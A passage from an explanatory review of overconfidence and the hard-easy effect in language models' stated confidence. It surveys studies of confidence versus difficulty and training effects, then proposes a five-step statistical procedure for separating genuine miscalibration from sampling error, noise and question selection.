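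Llama 3.2 90B, a later model, is a clearer example of confidence changing only in its overall level. The separate prompt lowered its confidence by about seven points on both school physics (from 87% to 80%) and expert physics (from 81% to 74%), so the hard-easy effect barely changed.

The strongest result comes from a small extra experiment that tested GPT-4o on 100 open-ended questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and 100 from SimpleQA.

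| When GPT-4o gave its confidence | NaturalQuestions: confidence and accuracy | SimpleQA: confidence and accuracy | Hard-easy slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With each answer | 77% and 74% | 87% and 31% | −1.2 |
| With ten answers | 78% and 74% | 78% and 36% | −1.0 |
| Separately | 75% and 74% | 25% and 36% | +0.3 |

When GPT-4o had to answer, its confidence was at least as high on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Its confidence was 50 points lower on the hard questions when it didn't have to answer, which was a slightly larger drop than was warranted. How SimpleQA's developers selected their questions can't explain this contrast, because the questions were the same in both cases. GPT-4o could evidently detect that the SimpleQA questions were hard, but it didn't use that information when it gave its confidence along with its answers. A genuine effect should look like this, although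 the exact slopes are uncertain with ten estimates per set.

The researchers suggest that answering gets in the way because it takes over the model's reasoning, and the model then falls back on a typical confidence figure. They haven't tested this explanation.

### Confidence in its own answers

Another possibility is that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing models the same question and answer, with the answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. They measured confidence as a percentage, on a scale of words from "very low" to "very high", and from the token probability of "true" when they asked whether the answer was correct.

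On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the six models were more confident in answers from their own turn, by an average of 18 points when confidence was measured in percentages, 27 in words and 16 in token probabilities. The 26% in the paper's summary is therefore close to the average for the word scale. The difference varied widely by model, and on the percentage scale it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 35 for Qwen3 30B and 11 for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested.

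The researchers put all four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so most of the answers weren't ones the model would have chosen. Since only one option is right, the confidence figures for the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they came from a user.

This shows a change in the general level of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't break the results down by difficulty, so the effect on the hard-easy slope is unknown. An equal increase on all questions would not change the slope. But confidence in some wrong answers rose from close to 0% when they were attributed to the user to as much as 60% when they were attributed to the model, while an answer already at 95% can rise by only 5 points. If low confidence generally rises more than high confidence, the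 model's confidence range narrows and the hard-easy effect grows.

### Can models tell which problems are hard?

A model can't adjust its confidence for difficulty it doesn't detect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), 38 models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and, in separate prompts, rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the ratings into four groups, from easiest to hardest.

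| Difficulty rating | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 67% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38% |

The models rated many of the hardest problems as hard, but their other ratings were weak predictors of whether they would succeed. The overall correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. It may be weak partly because it pools the models. If one model tends to give sevens and another fours, the pooled ratings can correlate weakly with accuracy even if each model ranks the problems well.

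Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem. This lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average. That difference could be chance, but the ratings clearly didn't rise to match the extra difficulty. A model can read such a passage without recognizing the difficulty it adds, and if it mistakes the passage for useful information, it has no obvious reason to lower its confidence.

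Models' behaviour may be more informative than their ratings. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. They compared this with several signals from the model under study:

| Signal | Rank correlation with difficulty on two sets of problems |
| --- | --- |
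| Answer changes when the problem is reworded | 0.56 and 0.53 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 and 0.57 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.26 and 0.24 |

The first two signals also worked among only the problems the model had solved. In one case, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer to a problem that three quarters of the other models missed. Across seven rewordings of the problem, it gave the right answer twice, a wrong one three times and no usable answer twice.

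A model that answers only once can use the length of its solution when it states its confidence, but not how it would have answered the rewordings. Part of the difficulty is therefore visible by then, even if it wasn't when the model first read the problem. The correlations are moderate, so much of the difficulty could remain hidden.

### Newer models

LifeEval's models date from 2024 and 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three newer models on practical computer tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program by typing commands. One, GLM-5.2, is a leading open-weight model, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of success before starting, then attempted it 32 times.

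| Model | Success, easier tasks | Success, harder tasks | Overconfidence, easier tasks | Overconfidence, harder tasks | Hard-easy slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 62% | +13 | +15 | −0.2 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 32% | +22 | +24 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 22% | +38 | +41 | −0.1 |

All three models were overconfident, the small ones badly, but their confidence fell almost as much as their success did on the harder tasks. With only 100 easier and 89 harder tasks, each slope could easily be off by 0.2 or more. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B shows that a model can be severely overconfident with little or no hard-easy effect. It still misjudged individual tasks, estimating an 18% chance of success on one that it solved once in 32 attempts and an 88% chance on another that it never solved.

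Khaitan and colleagues report forecasts for unsolved mathematics problems that follow a similar pattern. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 5% of the problems for which it forecast a 50% to 59% chance of success, and 38% of those for which it forecast 80% to 89%. Its mean forecast rose by 30 percentage points between these two groups and its success rate by 33, so it was about equally overconfident in both. However, the higher-confidence group contains only eight problems, and the problems are grouped by the model's confidence rather than by difficulty.

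In these studies, the models gave their confidence before they had an answer, as in the answer-free method. This may be why their confidence followed difficulty fairly well, but the economics problems show that asking in advance isn't always enough.

Models can also be overconfident when difficulty is visible. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them, and every model overestimated its success. Overconfidence fell as Claude models became more capable, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at telling which tasks they would solve, which is a different ability from predicting average success realistically.

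### Training as a possible cause

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, give answers people like and solve problems correctly. Several studies suggest that this later training makes models overconfident.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used token probabilities to compare base models with their instruction-trained versions on MMLU. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised ECE from about 6 points to 19. Putting the questions in a chat format added only another 3 points.

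One likely reason is that developers reward right answers but not accurate confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Michael and colleagues add that human raters may prefer a confident tone.

This could explain a high level of confidence without explaining a hard-easy effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Its mean confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which means the standard deviation fell from about 8 percentage points to 3.

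Confidence that varies so little can't follow difficulty closely. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between tests with a standard deviation of 15 points. If its confidence varies by only 3 points, it can rise on average by at most about 0.2 points for each point of accuracy, so the hard-easy slope can't be shallower than −0.8. With the earlier spread of 8 points, the slope could have been as shallow as about −0.5. This kind of training could therefore strengthen the hard-easy effect as well as raise confidence overall.

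Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, seems to harm calibration less than reinforcement learning does. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), it gave much better calibration but a smaller gain in accuracy. The paper reports that the original model's attempts varied little in confidence, which left reinforcement learning with few well-calibrated attempts to strengthen. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning could restore calibration in Qwen3 models already trained with reinforcement learning.

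Such training can improve calibration mostly by changing the overall level of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning aimed specifically at calibration. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, it cut ECE from 47 points to 25. But the model's confidence also became slightly less informative about individual answers, as the chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 66% to 61%.

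Reinforcement learning doesn't always flatten confidence, however. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model and trained R1 with far more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, yet R1's slope on LifeEval was 0.05 and V3's was 0.78. The difference may come from R1's long reasoning before it states its confidence, in which it often recalled figures from the life tables. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in a mode without such reasoning. If that is the explanation, long reasoning should help more on questions where a model can work out its chances of being right, as it can with lifespans, than on questions where it can only estimate how certain it is.

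## Analyses that can tell a genuine effect from an artifact

A hard-easy slope can come from luck, noisy reports, a lopsided choice of questions, hidden difficulty, or a real failure to adjust confidence. Five steps, taken in order, can separate these causes. Steps 1 and 2 use established methods from educational testing and research on human overconfidence. Steps 3 to 5 are proposals, though each builds on earlier work.

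### Step 1 (established): measure difficulty without the scored answers

Researchers need to measure difficulty without using the scored answers, because luck in those answers can create a slope. They can use a feature of the questions fixed in advance, other models' results, or the model's own results on a separate half of the questions.

The best measure of difficulty is a feature stated in the question, such as the margin of error in the lifespan test, because it is in the model's input. Difficulty labels written for people, such as school level, are less reliable. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Claude 3 Sonnet got 43% of the high-school physics questions right in the quiz format, but 50% of the college ones.

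Measuring difficulty by other models' results avoids this problem but is somewhat less precise. Bao and colleagues measured the difficulty of a mathematics problem as the share of models that got it wrong, using a group of eight models but excluding the one they were studying. The full group's results agreed only moderately with difficulty labels based on human data, with rank correlations of 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on the other.

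The share of seven models that fail a problem is only a rough measure of its difficulty. If each model has a 50% chance of solving the problem, luck typically moves that share by 19 percentage points, and with 100 models it would still move it by 5. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

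Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, only the gap between the two matters:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a common extension that also gives each question a "discrimination", which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. With a discrimination of 2, these chances become 88% and 12%, so each question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply.

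If every language model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions exactly as a count of wrong answers would. It is more useful when different language models have answered different questions, because it accounts for how strong those models were. *Joint Estimation* also uses the probability a language model gives to the correct option, so 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a right answer. These probabilities carry more information than a right-or-wrong score, but some developers don't release them.

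*Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) already uses difficulty estimated from models' results to check their stated confidence. A test for the hard-easy effect should estimate difficulty without the results of the model under study, as Bao and colleagues did.

Leaving the model out isn't enough if models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time. A researcher uses one model's results to sort the questions into hard and easy, then scores the other. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model gets 75% right in both groups and shows no hard-easy effect. Now suppose the two models succeed or fail together on half the questions:

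| Result of the first model | Confidence of the second | Accuracy of the second | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong ("hard") | 75% | 37.5% | +37.5 |
| Right ("easy") | 75% | 87.5% | −12.5 |

The second model is still calibrated over all the questions and may have no way to tell the groups apart. Adding more questions, or more models that share the same mistakes, wouldn't remove the pattern. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because they cause all the good models to be marked wrong on the same questions.

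The models that Bao and colleagues used are likely to share mistakes, because they include two Gemma 3 models, as well as Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model built on it. A better group would draw on different developers and generations. Researchers can also count how often two models choose the same wrong option. On four-option questions with equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated mistakes would match a third of the time, so a much higher rate would suggest that the models' mistakes are related.

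The split-half method avoids shared mistakes on particular questions because it measures difficulty and overconfidence on different questions. Measuring difficulty by other models' results on the separate half would avoid them for the same reason. However, neither method shows whether the model could have recognized the difficulty. Only a feature that the model can read from the question can show that, so such a feature should be the main measure of difficulty wherever one exists.

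### Step 2 (established): repeat the questions and correct for noise

Asking the model each question several times, in a new conversation each time, shows how much its confidence and answers vary. The variance of the confidence reports on each question, averaged over all questions, estimates the response noise. With two reports per question, this is half the average squared difference between them. Some runs should also reword the prompt, since repeating the same prompt doesn't show how its wording affects the responses.

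Repeating the test removes only part of the luck in accuracy. In ten-question tests drawn from the realistic pool described by Merkle, luck typically moves accuracy by 14 points. If the model draws a new answer each time, with the same chance of being right, averaging ten runs cuts this to about 8 points. The rest comes from which questions were on the test. If the model gives the same answer to a question every time, averaging ten runs doesn't reduce the luck at all.

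Research on human skill offers two ways to correct for the remaining luck. Studies of the Dunning-Kruger effect have the same problem as studies of the hard-easy effect, except that they compare people instead of tests.

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out how far luck distorts an ordinary regression. Their formula is equivalent to the one given earlier for tests. Rearranging it gives what statisticians call an errors-in-variables correction, in which reliability is the share of the variance that isn't luck:

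true slope = (1 + observed slope) ÷ reliability − 1

In the earlier example of ten-question tests, reliability was 0.61, and a judge with a real slope of −0.6 had an observed slope of −0.76. The correction gives 0.24 ÷ 0.61 − 1, which is about −0.6, the real slope.

This correction is easy to get wrong. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) tested whether poorly performing students and debaters would still overestimate their exam and tournament results after a correction for unreliable tests. According to Feld and colleagues, the study divided the slope of overestimation on performance by the test's reliability, which makes the bias worse. In the ten-question example, this would turn −0.76 into −1.25, as if confidence fell when accuracy rose. This happens because luck affects overestimation as well as performance, and dividing by reliability doesn't remove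 it from overestimation.

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that regression to the mean and people's general tendency to rate themselves above average could together explain the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Feld and colleagues report that Krueger and Mueller measured skill with one test and overestimation with another, much like the split-half method. This removes the shared luck but shrinks any real slope toward zero. Scores on their two versions of the difficult test correlated at only 0.17, and those on the easy test at 0.56. A real slope of −0.6 would then appear as about −0.10 on the difficult test and −0.34 on the easy one, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists.

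An instrumental variable solves both problems. It is a second measure of skill whose luck is unrelated to the luck in the first:

true slope = covariance(score, second measure) ÷ covariance(first measure, second measure)

Here the score is overconfidence, calculated from the first measure. The two measures share skill but not luck, so luck drops out of both covariances on average. In the ten-question example, the covariances would be −0.0135 and 0.0225, a ratio of −0.6. The ratio would be the same for tests of any length, although short tests would make it less precise. If the two measures are halves of one test, this method is the same as the split-half method followed by a correction for flattening.

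Feld and colleagues tried the method on 67 economics students at Maastricht University, who predicted an exam grade four weeks before the exam. Students whose predictions were within 0.25 points entered a lottery for a gift voucher. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 67 students predicted an average grade of 7.07 and got 6.45. The ordinary regression slope of overestimation on exam grade was −0.77. With first-year grades as the instrument, the slope was −0.60, with a standard error of 0.07.

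These two slopes imply that about 58% of the variance in exam grades reflected lasting skill. Luck therefore made the effect look larger, but most of the slope remained after correcting for it. Feld and colleagues think the real effect could be somewhat larger than the corrected slope, because good luck in the first year might have made some students more confident.

An instrumental variable removes the effect of luck but not of hidden difficulty, so it doesn't show whether the students were unreasonable. Four weeks before an exam, weaker students may not know how weak they are.

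The chance errors in the instrument must also be independent of those in the measured accuracy. For a language model, accuracy on different questions about the same topics should work. Accuracy on a second run of the same questions would not, because an unlucky choice of questions affects both runs. Other models' results on the same questions fail for the same reason if the models share mistakes. The method also needs a reasonable number of topics that really differ in difficulty. If they hardly differ, the covariance in the denominator is close to zero and the estimate can be far off.

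The students gave their predictions before the exam, but models usually give their confidence with their answers, so that confidence may already reflect part of their luck. For instance, it may be higher when a test happens to ask about facts the model recalls well. Suppose that luck accounts for 40% of the variance in accuracy and the real slope is −0.6. By Feld and colleagues' formula for this case, the observed slope would be −0.76 if confidence reflected none of the luck, but −0.56 if it reflected half. Correcting the second figure as if confidence reflected none would give about −0.27, which makes the effect look much too small. The instrumental variable still works if its own luck is unrelated to both the luck that confidence reflects and the luck that it doesn't.

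Neither correction removes the shift toward the middle in reports near the ends of the confidence scale. The variance of the repeated reports indicates how large that shift could be, and averaging the reports in step 5 lets researchers correct for it.

### Step 3 (proposal): simulate a calibrated model

Merkle showed that a judge calibrated on every question still shows a hard-easy effect. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's slope is steeper than a calibrated model's would be on the same test, rather than whether it is negative.

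The simulation needs only the model's reported confidence. If the model gave an answer 80% confidence, the simulation randomly marks it right with 80% probability. The researcher does this for every answer, calculates the slope the same way as for the real data, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. Merkle and Dorst each simulated judges in a similar way to study human confidence.

There is a trap if the researcher still measures difficulty with the scored answers. The simulation treats the reported confidence as true, so a model whose confidence barely changes between tests becomes a simulated model whose real accuracy barely changes either. Luck then causes most of the variation in simulated accuracy and makes the simulated slope steep. The table uses the three judges from the section on sampling error, whose tests differ in real accuracy by 15 points:

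| Questions per test | Perfect judge: observed and simulated slopes | Judge with a real slope of −0.6: observed and simulated slopes | Judge with constant confidence: observed and simulated slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.39 and −0.39 | −0.76 and −0.80 | −1 and −1 |
| 100 | −0.06 and −0.06 | −0.62 and −0.29 | −1 and −1 |
| 1,000 | −0.006 and −0.006 | −0.60 and −0.04 | −1 and −1 |

With ten questions per test, the judge with a real effect has a slightly shallower slope than its calibrated simulation, so the comparison would wrongly find no real effect. It would also find none in a judge that always gives the same confidence, however long the tests were.

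Using an outside measure of difficulty from step 1 fixes this. Each test's overconfidence score in the simulation is then due only to chance and unrelated to the outside measure, so the simulated slopes average zero whatever the model's confidence looks like. Their spread shows how large a slope chance alone could produce. With 20 tests of 100 questions each and the same 15-point differences, about 95% of simulated slopes would lie within 0.11 of zero. A real slope of −0.6 would be far outside that range, as would the slope of −1 for a judge with constant confidence.

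The random draws should also reflect how mistakes cluster. If one misjudged city affects 24 pairs in a quiz, treating the pairs as independent questions understates how much results can vary by chance. The researcher can estimate from other tests how strongly mistakes on related questions are correlated, and build that correlation into the draws.

A second version of the simulation can include response noise. It takes each question's average confidence as the model's belief, adds noise of the size measured in step 2, and cuts off values beyond the ends of the scale. If this version reproduces the observed slope and the noiseless version doesn't, noise is enough to explain the slope. This version is only approximate when the noise is large, because the averages are already pulled somewhat toward the middle of the scale.

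### Step 4 (proposal): compare ways of choosing questions from one pool

Drawing every set of questions from one pool avoids the other differences between existing studies. The pool could be every pair of countries, with the question of which has more people. The researcher would divide it at random into three parts and treat them differently:

- From one part, draw questions at random.
- Give another part to people who write quizzes, and ask them to pick the questions they would use.
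- Run a model on the remaining part and keep only the questions it gets wrong.

Several models, including the filter model, a close relative and some models from other developers, would then answer all three sets. Before selection, the three parts differ only by chance, so any difference between the finished sets that is larger than chance would produce must come from the selection. The ratio of the two populations, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used in 1980, would measure difficulty in every set.

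If question choice explains the hard-easy effect, the slope should be close to zero on the random questions and clearly negative when the picked or filtered sets serve as the hard tests. If models fail to adjust to difficulty, the slope should be negative within the random set too. A filter should also worsen results most for the model whose failures were used to build it and for related models.

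The analysis must fit a separate hard-easy slope to each set. Juslin and colleagues considered comparing their random and selected samples by adding accuracy as a control variable, but rejected this because the slope was steeper in the selected samples, so a single adjustment for difficulty would not fit both.

These comparisons need large question sets. Juslin and colleagues found a five-point gap in overconfidence between random and selected samples of equal difficulty. A researcher would need roughly 1,250 questions in each set to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that size in one model.

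Weighting can correct for a filter that keeps some questions of every kind at known rates. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A filter that keeps all 200 failures and a random third of the successes leaves 467 questions, of which the model got 57% right. Counting each surviving success three times brings accuracy back to 80%. Weighting can't correct for a filter that removes every success, which is one reason for benchmark developers to publish some of the questions they reject.

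### Step 5 (proposal): average, recalibrate and test what remains

A recalibration curve maps each confidence level a model reports to the accuracy of its answers at that level. If answers given 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the curve maps 90% to 75%. Researchers often use such curves to improve calibration, but they can also use them to study the hard-easy effect by checking whether any error that tracks difficulty remains after the correction.

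The example of the judge who reports 50%, 70% or 90% with noise shows that the order of the operations matters. The judge is right 65% of the time when it reports 50%, 70% of the time when it reports 70%, and 75% of the time when it reports 90%. Recalibrating single reports therefore replaces 50% with 65%, leaves 70% unchanged, and replaces 90% with 75%.

When the judge's true chance of being right is 50%, two of every four reports are 50%, one is 70% and one is 90%, for an average of 65%. Recalibration changes the 50% reports to 65%, leaves the 70% report unchanged and lowers the 90% report to 75%. The average rises to 68.75%, so the judge's overconfidence on these questions grows from 15 points to 18.75.

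If the researcher first averages many reports on each question, the averages settle at 65%, 70% and 75% for questions with true chances of 50%, 70% and 90%. The noise no longer mixes the groups, so the recalibration curve can map each average to the right value. The last column of the table shows a judge that always says 70% on the same questions:

| True chance | Single reports | Single reports, recalibrated | Averaged, then recalibrated | Judge that always says 70% |
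| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 65% | 68.75% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 75% | 71.25% | 90% | 70% |
| Hard-easy slope | −0.75 | −0.94 | 0 | −1 |

Recalibrating single reports makes the slope steeper, because the curve moves every noisy report towards the overall average. Averaging first and then recalibrating removes the slope. Neither procedure helps the judge that always reports 70%, because its average report and its overall accuracy are both 70%, which leaves the curve nothing to correct.

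The number of reports needed depends on the noise. With a straight-line recalibration, the noisy judge's slope would be −0.6 after averaging ten reports and −0.13 after averaging 100. Far fewer are needed for language models because their reports are more stable. After averaging ten of Sun and colleagues' GPT-4o reports, noise would account for about 5% of the variation between questions.

For the same reason, averaging alone does little to help when a model is consistently overconfident. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tests combining the model's confidence over three sampled answers. On expert chemistry questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 57 points with this method, compared with 48.5 with a single answer.

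The researcher should fit the recalibration curve on one set of questions and test it on another, so that the same chance errors don't affect both the fit and the test. Both sets should have the same mix of difficulty. A single curve must cover all the questions, because separate curves for hard and easy ones would remove any hard-easy effect by design. On the second set, the researcher then uses a regression to predict whether each answer is right from its recalibrated confidence and an observable measure of difficulty. If the difficulty measure still improves the prediction, the language model's confidence has left out some information about difficulty.

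This step should mostly remove the effect of a compressed scale like GPT-4o's, because one curve can stretch the scale. Researchers should therefore report the slope before and after recalibration. If averaged reports have a steep slope that one curve removes, and the noise measured in step 2 is too small to explain that slope, the model can tell the questions apart but expresses the difference badly.

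### Why overall calibration is not enough

The judge that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated over the whole pool, like the judge in the two-topic example. The noisy judge is also perfectly calibrated over the pool after its single reports are recalibrated, although its slope is −0.94. An ECE of zero therefore doesn't rule out a hard-easy effect, because errors on hard and easy questions can cancel.

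A stricter requirement is that confidence should match accuracy within each level of difficulty. Computer scientists call calibration within many overlapping groups multicalibration. Failing this requirement doesn't by itself show that the model made a mistake, because the model may not have had the information to tell how difficult each question was. To call the remaining slope genuine, a researcher must show that the model had that information.

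Akimitsu added irrelevant passages to economics problems. On the quarter of problems that the models had rated easiest, the passages cut accuracy from 67% to 49%. A researcher could easily count the passages as visible difficulty because they are in plain sight, but the models' difficulty ratings didn't rise. If errors in confidence tracked these passages, the models would be failing to detect difficulty, not failing to use difficulty they had already detected.

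The most direct evidence comes from prompting the same model differently. For example, GPT-4o's confidence on SimpleQA fell from 87% to 25% when it estimated its success separately.

Other self-ratings can provide similar evidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to rate effort, ability and other aspects of their work, and lastly their confidence. They measured how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks.

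Picking the best of several ratings after the fact exaggerates this advantage somewhat. But the result is more interesting because the model had already given its effort and ability ratings when it stated its confidence, so it could have used them. To test for a hard-easy effect, one would check whether these ratings predict the error that remains between difficulty levels after recalibration.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict something from that activity, such as whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which probes scored 60% to 80% on the same scale at separating right answers from wrong ones, on questions where stated confidence scored close to chance. It also cites work that found separate internal directions for stated confidence and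 for how likely the answer is to be right.

Such probes show that the information exists inside the model, but not that the model could have used it when stating its confidence. The researcher trains the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, while the model has had no such training in reading its own activations. A probe is therefore weaker evidence than a different prompt that gets the model to state the information.

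Another test changes something irrelevant while keeping the information the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed identical answers to either the model or a user, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference in confidence. They found that presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining. If this change also made the hard-easy slope shallower, rather than just lowering confidence everywhere, it would show that the model's original confidence had failed to reflect difficulty it could detect.

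### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the slope if each explanation were the only cause. Steps 3 and 5 use the outside measure of difficulty from step 1. "Visible features" are features of the question that the model can read and whose importance it has had a chance to learn.

| Explanation | Step 1: outside measure of difficulty | Step 2: correction for luck in accuracy | Step 3: comparison with a calibrated simulation | Step 4: random questions only | Step 5: averaging, then recalibration |
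| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling error in accuracy | Disappears | Disappears | Within the simulated range | Remains if difficulty comes from the scored answers | Disappears |
| Response noise and scale ends | Remains | Remains | Outside the range, unless the simulation includes noise | Remains | Disappears |
| Compressed confidence scale | Remains | Remains | Outside the range | Remains | Disappears |
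| Hidden difficulty | Disappears with visible features, remains with other measures | Remains | Within the range with visible features | Remains with other measures | Disappears with visible features |
| Choice of questions | Remains if the hard questions are filtered ones | Remains | Outside the range | Disappears | Remains if the hard questions are filtered ones |
| Neglect of visible difficulty | Remains | Remains | Outside the range | Remains | Remains, and the model had the information |

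No single column separates all six explanations. Several probably apply at once in real data, so the size of the change at each step matters more than whether the slope passes or fails. For example, if the slope went from −0.8 to −0.5 after averaging and recalibration, that would suggest noise or compression caused about 0.3 of the original 0.8.

### Which steps existing studies have taken

Many of the language-model studies already have a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the scored answers. Fewer repeat their questions. None of the studies' main analyses compares the observed slope with a calibrated simulation or varies how researchers select questions from one pool.

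| Study | Steps met, fully or in part |
| --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, existing question sets | None, since difficulty comes from the scored answers |
| Michael and colleagues, lifespan test | Step 1. Life tables make the correction for luck unnecessary, and nobody selected the questions for failures. Part of step 5, because the question states the margin |
| *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* | Step 1 for education levels. Part of step 5, because GPT-4o's separate estimates show that it could detect difficulty |
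| *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* | Part of step 1, through rankings of how widely programmers use each language |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Step 1, by choice of benchmark. Part of step 5, through ratings of effort and ability |
| Chhikara | Step 1, by choice of question set and by adding answer options |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Step 1, by type of question. Part of step 2, with three runs |
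| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Step 1, through clean and buried evidence |
| Sun and colleagues | Part of step 2, with six runs per question for two models |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Part of step 2, with 32 attempts at each task |
| Bao and colleagues | Step 1, through other models' results, though they studied signals of difficulty and not overconfidence |
| Khaitan and colleagues | None, since they did not compare levels of difficulty |
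| *Frontier models need only one text* | None, for the same reason |

Some of the missing analyses wouldn't need new experiments. Sun and colleagues already have six confidence reports from GPT-4o on each question, and the logic rule behind each question was fixed in advance. Researchers could sort the questions by rule, run a calibrated simulation, and test what remains after averaging and recalibration. The lifespan test would need about ten reports per question. Researchers could then check whether one recalibration curve per model removes the chat models' steep slopes. The curve could not remove the slope for a model like Claude Haiku 3 if its confidence stays near 80% at every margin.
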